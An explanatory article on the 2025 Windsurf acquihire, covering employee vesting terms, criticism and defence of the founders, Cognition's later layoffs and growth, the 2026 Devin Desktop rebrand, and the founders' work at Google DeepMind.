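Cognition promised that every Windsurf employee would share in the proceeds. According to Maginative, it waived all vesting cliffs and offered accelerated vesting "for work to date". Wang gives a more generous account, in which staff received all four years of their grants.

Take two employees who each hold 48,000 options that vest over four years with a one-year cliff. That works out at 1,000 options a month, except that nothing vests until the end of the first year, when the first 12,000 vest together. One employee has been there for 8 months and the other for 18. Assuming monthly vesting after the cliff, they would have earned:

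| Terms | 8 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vesting | 0 | 18,000 |
| Cliff waived, credit for work to date | 8,000 | 18,000 |
| Full acceleration | 48,000 | 48,000 |

Credit for work to date helps only the newer employee, because someone past the cliff has already earned those options. Full acceleration gives both employees their entire grants, which for the newer one is six times as much as credit for work to date.

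It is unclear which version applied. Cognition's phrase "work to date" suggests the smaller benefit, because it would not normally describe three years that employees had yet to work. But the terms list accelerated vesting separately from the waived cliffs, and if acceleration covered only time already served, it would add nothing to the waiver for either employee in this example. That makes Wang's version a little more likely, and as chief executive he was in a position to know. The merger agreement would settle the question, but neither company has published it.

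An option is worth the share price minus what its holder must pay to buy the share, so the number of options alone doesn't show how much money people received. If that difference were $2, for example, the 8-month employee would receive nothing under ordinary vesting, $16,000 with credit for work to date, and $96,000 with full acceleration. If Cognition paid less per share than the employee's purchase price, even 48,000 vested options would be worth nothing, unless the companies adjusted the terms. Newer employees were at greater risk of this, because startups usually set a higher purchase price as their valuation rises. Most of Windsurf's staff had joined after investors valued it at $1.25 billion.

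## Were the founders unfair to their staff?

Anger at Mohan and Chen continued after Cognition bought Windsurf. Five days after the purchase, on 19 July 2025, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla wrote on X that Windsurf was a bad example of "founders leaving their teams behind and not even sharing the proceeds", and that he would not work with its founders next time. NDTV collected this and other reactions, including a remark by Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, about "an unspoken covenant that as a founder, you go down with the ship". Wu said this had changed over the past year and called the change disappointing, although his own company had just gained from it.

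Spenser Skates, who runs the software company Amplitude, compared the episode to the 2012 wreck of the Costa Concordia, whose captain fled the ship and left passengers and crew behind. The comparison is overdone, since 32 people died in the wreck. But Skates had recently made both ordinary acquisitions and acquihires himself, and he still found this deal egregious.

### What startup staff are promised

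People who join a startup often accept a lower salary than a large company would pay and a fair chance that the business will fail. In return, they get shares or options that could be worth a lot if somebody buys the company. Garfinkle (2025), in *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees*, calls this "a social contract of sorts". Much of this contract is unwritten. Employees trust the founders to argue for as many of them as possible when a buyer appears, and critics complain that Mohan and Chen took a deal that left out about 250 people.

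Skates advised employees to ask founders outright whether they are going to leave. Henry Shi, a co-founder of Super.com, told Garfinkle that early employees may have too little leverage to get better terms, whatever they ask.

Khosla's wording goes too far in one respect, because employees with vested equity apparently did share in Google's money. The complaint therefore holds mainly for newer employees. Walker at first called the founders' conduct "beyond crass". He softened the post after learning that vested employees had shared in the money, but was "still uneasy".

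Another argument against the deal holds even if the founders acted in good faith. Danco (2025), in *A startup is a bundle, and Windsurf broke the bundle*, first suspected that the founders had turned an offer for the company into an offer for themselves, but later concluded that this reading did not hold up. Danco still worries about the precedent, which he explains with cable television. Suppose one viewer would pay $10 a month for a history channel and $3 for a sports channel, and another would pay the reverse. If the seller charges $10 a channel, each viewer buys one and the seller collects $20. At $3 a channel, both viewers buy both and the seller collects $12. If the seller bundles the two channels for $13, both viewers buy the bundle and the seller collects $26.

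Startup shares serve a similar purpose. An engineer might prefer a quick sale to a company that wants engineers, while an investor might prefer to build a larger business and sell it later. Because both hold stock in the same company, they normally get paid from the same sale. Google paid for the researchers separately from the business. If buyers can do that, Danco argues, sought-after engineers will ask for separate terms when they join, and founders will find it harder to recruit everyone else. Danco concedes that the comparison is simplified, since investors already get some protection that employees lack. The comparison does explain why so many people with no stake in Windsurf cared what happened to its staff.

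### The defence

Garry Tan, who runs the startup programme Y Combinator, wrote that Mohan and his team "don't deserve to be dragged". He expected that their decision to sell would look right in the long term, and asked everyone to stand down "given what really happened". In the post that NDTV quotes, he did not explain what had happened.

Jeff Wang, who had more reason than most to resent the founders, called them great founders in his account of the weekend and acknowledged that the situation must have been difficult for them too. His courtesy is weak evidence of how they had treated the staff, because he was about to run Windsurf under a new owner and had nothing to gain from a feud.

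The investor Jason Lemkin gave the most specific defence, in a podcast with Harry Stebbings and Rory O'Driscoll that SaaStr wrote up. Lemkin did not believe that anyone had wanted to save "5% of their consideration by sticking it to people". He thought employees missed out only because of how the deal was structured. The newsletter Stratechery blamed the "stinky deal" on interference by merger regulators.

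The deal's structure explains why unvested options did not pay out automatically, but not why nobody fixed the problem. A board can usually speed up employees' vesting, so Windsurf could probably have let staff turn their options into shares before it paid the dividend. It could also have paid them a bonus. Merger law forbids neither. Cognition waived the vesting cliffs within three days, in a deal that was apparently about a tenth the size of Google's. Cognition had a reason to be generous because it wanted the staff. Google did not want most of them, so they needed the founders to bargain on their behalf.

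Mohan and Chen may have tried to get better terms for their staff. They issued a joint statement when they left, but neither appears to have explained publicly how they weighed the staff's interests, or whether they asked Google or Windsurf's board for better terms. Every account of their motives therefore comes from other people. Confidentiality clauses may prevent them from explaining, and their silence should not count as an admission.

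### Whether they had a better option

Lemkin thought the founders had little choice, because Windsurf's annual recurring revenue had apparently fallen from $100 million to $82 million in about 90 days. In that situation, he said, "you've got to find a lily pad to jump on". O'Driscoll was less sympathetic. Investors had been ready to value the company at about $3 billion only months before, and he thought Mohan had chosen Google's money over independence without hesitation.

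The fall in revenue that worried Lemkin may never have happened, since the $100 million figure is doubtful. But Windsurf was in a worse position than in February. It had lost most of its direct access to Claude and had spent two months waiting for a sale that fell through. Investors who had liked the company at a $2.85 billion valuation would have wanted to reassess it. Selling the whole company to Google might have been better for the staff, but it would probably have meant a merger review lasting months, and the previous wait had already hurt Windsurf.

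Taking Google's offer was therefore reasonable, but the terms are harder to defend. Google wanted Mohan, Chen and the researchers badly enough to pay $2.4 billion, so the founders were in a strong position to insist on something for everyone else. If they did insist and Google or the investors refused, they deserve much less of the blame.

### Whether the cash left behind could have paid everyone

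The founders left the company with its product, its customers and, according to the podcast hosts, about $100 million in cash. Neither Windsurf nor Cognition has confirmed that figure. Divided equally among 250 people, $100 million would be $400,000 each.

A fairer test is to value the unvested options at Google's price. The $100 million in cash was about 4% of $2.4 billion, so it could have covered the remaining employees' unvested options if those came to 4% of the company or less. The true share is not public, but Lemkin's 5%, or $120 million, suggests he had a similar cost in mind. There was probably enough money to treat the staff well.

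Employees with only unvested options had no right to the $100 million, though. If the company had closed, whatever remained after its debts would have gone to shareholders. Someone would have had to decide to pay the staff. The money also had to cover salaries and the bills for outside AI models, so handing all of it out would have ended the business that Windsurf said it would continue.

The company could have avoided that difficulty by paying staff out of Google's money before it paid the dividend. The podcast's hosts estimated that about $500 million of the money went on tax, which is close to the US federal corporate rate of 21% on the full $2.4 billion. A company can normally deduct what it pays its employees, so at that rate a $100 million bonus would have cost the shareholders about $79 million, or just over 3% of the $2.4 billion.

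### Whether they could foresee a rescue

Wang's report of several interested buyers and the two refusals that Dotan and Newcomer heard about both concern the weekend, after the founders had left, so neither shows what Mohan and Chen knew on the Friday. They did know that the company had a working product, tens of millions of dollars in revenue and a large sales team, and a company like that will usually find a buyer at some price. If Cognition paid $220 million and received $100 million in cash, it paid only about $120 million for everything else. Both figures come from the same circle of podcasters, so they do not confirm each other.

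Windsurf and Cognition also shared an investor, Founders Fund, which Fortune's *The exclusivity on OpenAI's $3 billion acquisition for coding startup Windsurf* (2025) lists among Windsurf's backers. This connection made Cognition a more natural buyer, but there is no evidence that Founders Fund arranged the sale.

The founders could thus have foreseen a sale of some kind, but they could not have foreseen, or responsibly relied on, a sale within three days that gave every employee a share. They may have had a reason not to plan one. The hosts of the podcast pointed out that Google's deal required Windsurf to look like a viable independent company. If the founders had already lined up a buyer for the rest of the company, the two deals would have looked more like a single acquisition, which the structure was meant to avoid.

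### The staff under Cognition

The relief was short for some of them, because Cognition laid off 30 people from the Windsurf team about three weeks after the purchase. It then offered buyouts of nine months' salary to the roughly 200 who remained, according to an email seen by The Information. Those who stayed were to work six days and at least 80 hours a week. *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (Riley, 2026) quotes Wu's message to them: "We don't believe in work-life balance."

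Wang defended the offer to Axios, saying that Cognition would also pay for nine months of health care and that it was "not like we're doing a negative thing". He said the company wanted people to know what they were signing up for, and he expected "the vast majority" to stay. The number who stayed is not public.

Nine months' pay is more generous than most redundancy packages, and someone who had joined Windsurf that spring could leave with more than they had earned there. The choice was still hard for anybody with children or a health condition. Cognition made these decisions, and Mohan and Chen had no say in them. But such decisions can follow when a company loses its founders and has to find a new owner in a weekend.

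Wang, who started as interim chief executive, was still running Windsurf in August 2025. In June 2026, he and Wu announced the product that replaced the Windsurf editor. It is unclear what became of Graham Moreno, the interim president.

### From Windsurf to Devin Desktop

That product was Devin Desktop, the name Cognition gave the editor on 2 June 2026 (Cognition, *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop*, 2026). Existing users received it as an ordinary update and kept the same plan and price. It is still a full IDE, but it opens on a board where developers manage several coding agents, some running on their own computers and others in the cloud. Agents can share context, and the board also accepts agents from other companies, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Agent.

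Wu and Wang (2026) argued in *Devin Desktop and the multi-agent future of software engineering* that software engineers increasingly manage agents instead of working alongside one at a time. Cognition also replaced Cascade, the agent that Mohan's team had built into the editor, with Devin Local, which its engineers rewrote from scratch. Cognition claimed that Devin Local used up to 30% fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write), and kept Cascade available only until 1 July. Less than a year after the founders left, Cognition had retired both the Windsurf name and the agent, though it kept the underlying editor.

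Cognition's value rose quickly over the same period. Investors had valued it at $4 billion around the time it bought Windsurf. The table lists its later funding rounds, with the first two taken from Riley and the third from Cognition (2026). Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Round | Raised | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | over $1 billion | $26 billion | $492 million | 53 |
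| September 2026 | over $2 billion | $48 billion | nearly $900 million | about 53 |
| December 2026 | over $3 billion | $78 billion | over $1.4 billion | about 56 |

The last column barely changes, so the increase in valuation in 2026 came mostly from revenue growth rather than from investors paying more for each dollar of sales. Khosla Ventures was among the firms that led the December round. That is consistent with what Vinod Khosla wrote in 2025, because he criticized the founders, not the company that took in their staff.

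These numbers don't clearly vindicate Tan, because Windsurf's contribution to them is hard to isolate. The $82 million in ARR that Cognition bought equals about 6% of Cognition's December run-rate. Windsurf's revenue has presumably grown since, and its sales team probably helped to sell Devin, but Cognition does not publish a breakdown and credited only Devin products in its December announcement.

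How much former Windsurf employees gained is just as uncertain, because the companies have not said how they split the payment between cash and shares, or what people who took the buyout were allowed to keep. The split matters because Cognition's valuation rose more than nineteenfold between July 2025 and December 2026. An employee paid in cash has had no part in that growth, while one who received $100,000 in Cognition shares at the start could now hold well over $1 million, even though each new funding round reduces existing holders' percentages.

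Mohan and Chen made their decision based on what they knew on 11 July 2025, and Wu's company, not theirs, decided to share the proceeds. Even a large gain for every employee would therefore not show that the founders had treated them fairly. For the same reason, the layoffs and the 80-hour weeks do not prove that the founders were careless.

### The founders at Google

Mohan is now a director of engineering at Google DeepMind, according to his speaker biography for a Google Cloud event. He leads the team behind Antigravity, Google's coding environment built around agents that can write code, operate a web browser, check that an application works, and run tasks in parallel. Schneider (2026), in *How agents are reshaping software engineering*, still described him as Antigravity's lead on 30 November 2026. According to AI Engineer's *Kevin Hou*, Hou also went to Google and leads product engineering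 for Antigravity, as he did at Codeium and Windsurf. Chen joined Google DeepMind with Mohan, but his role there is unclear.

Google uses Antigravity's agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, across several products, according to Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*. Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, expects that in about 12 months models will be able to do the work of the harnesses startups are racing to build.

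Mohan has come to a similar view. In Kleiner Perkins' *Google DeepMind's Vision for Agent-First Development* (2026), he said that "anything you build around the model" is "a massively depreciating asset". If he already believed this in July 2025, he would have had a sincere reason to leave a company that mostly built around other people's models, and to think its shares were worth less than the staff hoped. Kleiner Perkins was one of Windsurf's main investors, so its hosting him suggests that at least one backer bore him no grudge.

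Cognition's growth counts against that view so far. It sells agents, relies partly on other companies' models, and nearly tripled its run-rate revenue between May and December 2026. An independent Windsurf might have benefited from the same demand, but its access to Claude would have been in doubt and it would have had no Devin to sell. Cognition's success is therefore only weak evidence of what Mohan and Chen gave up on their employees' behalf.
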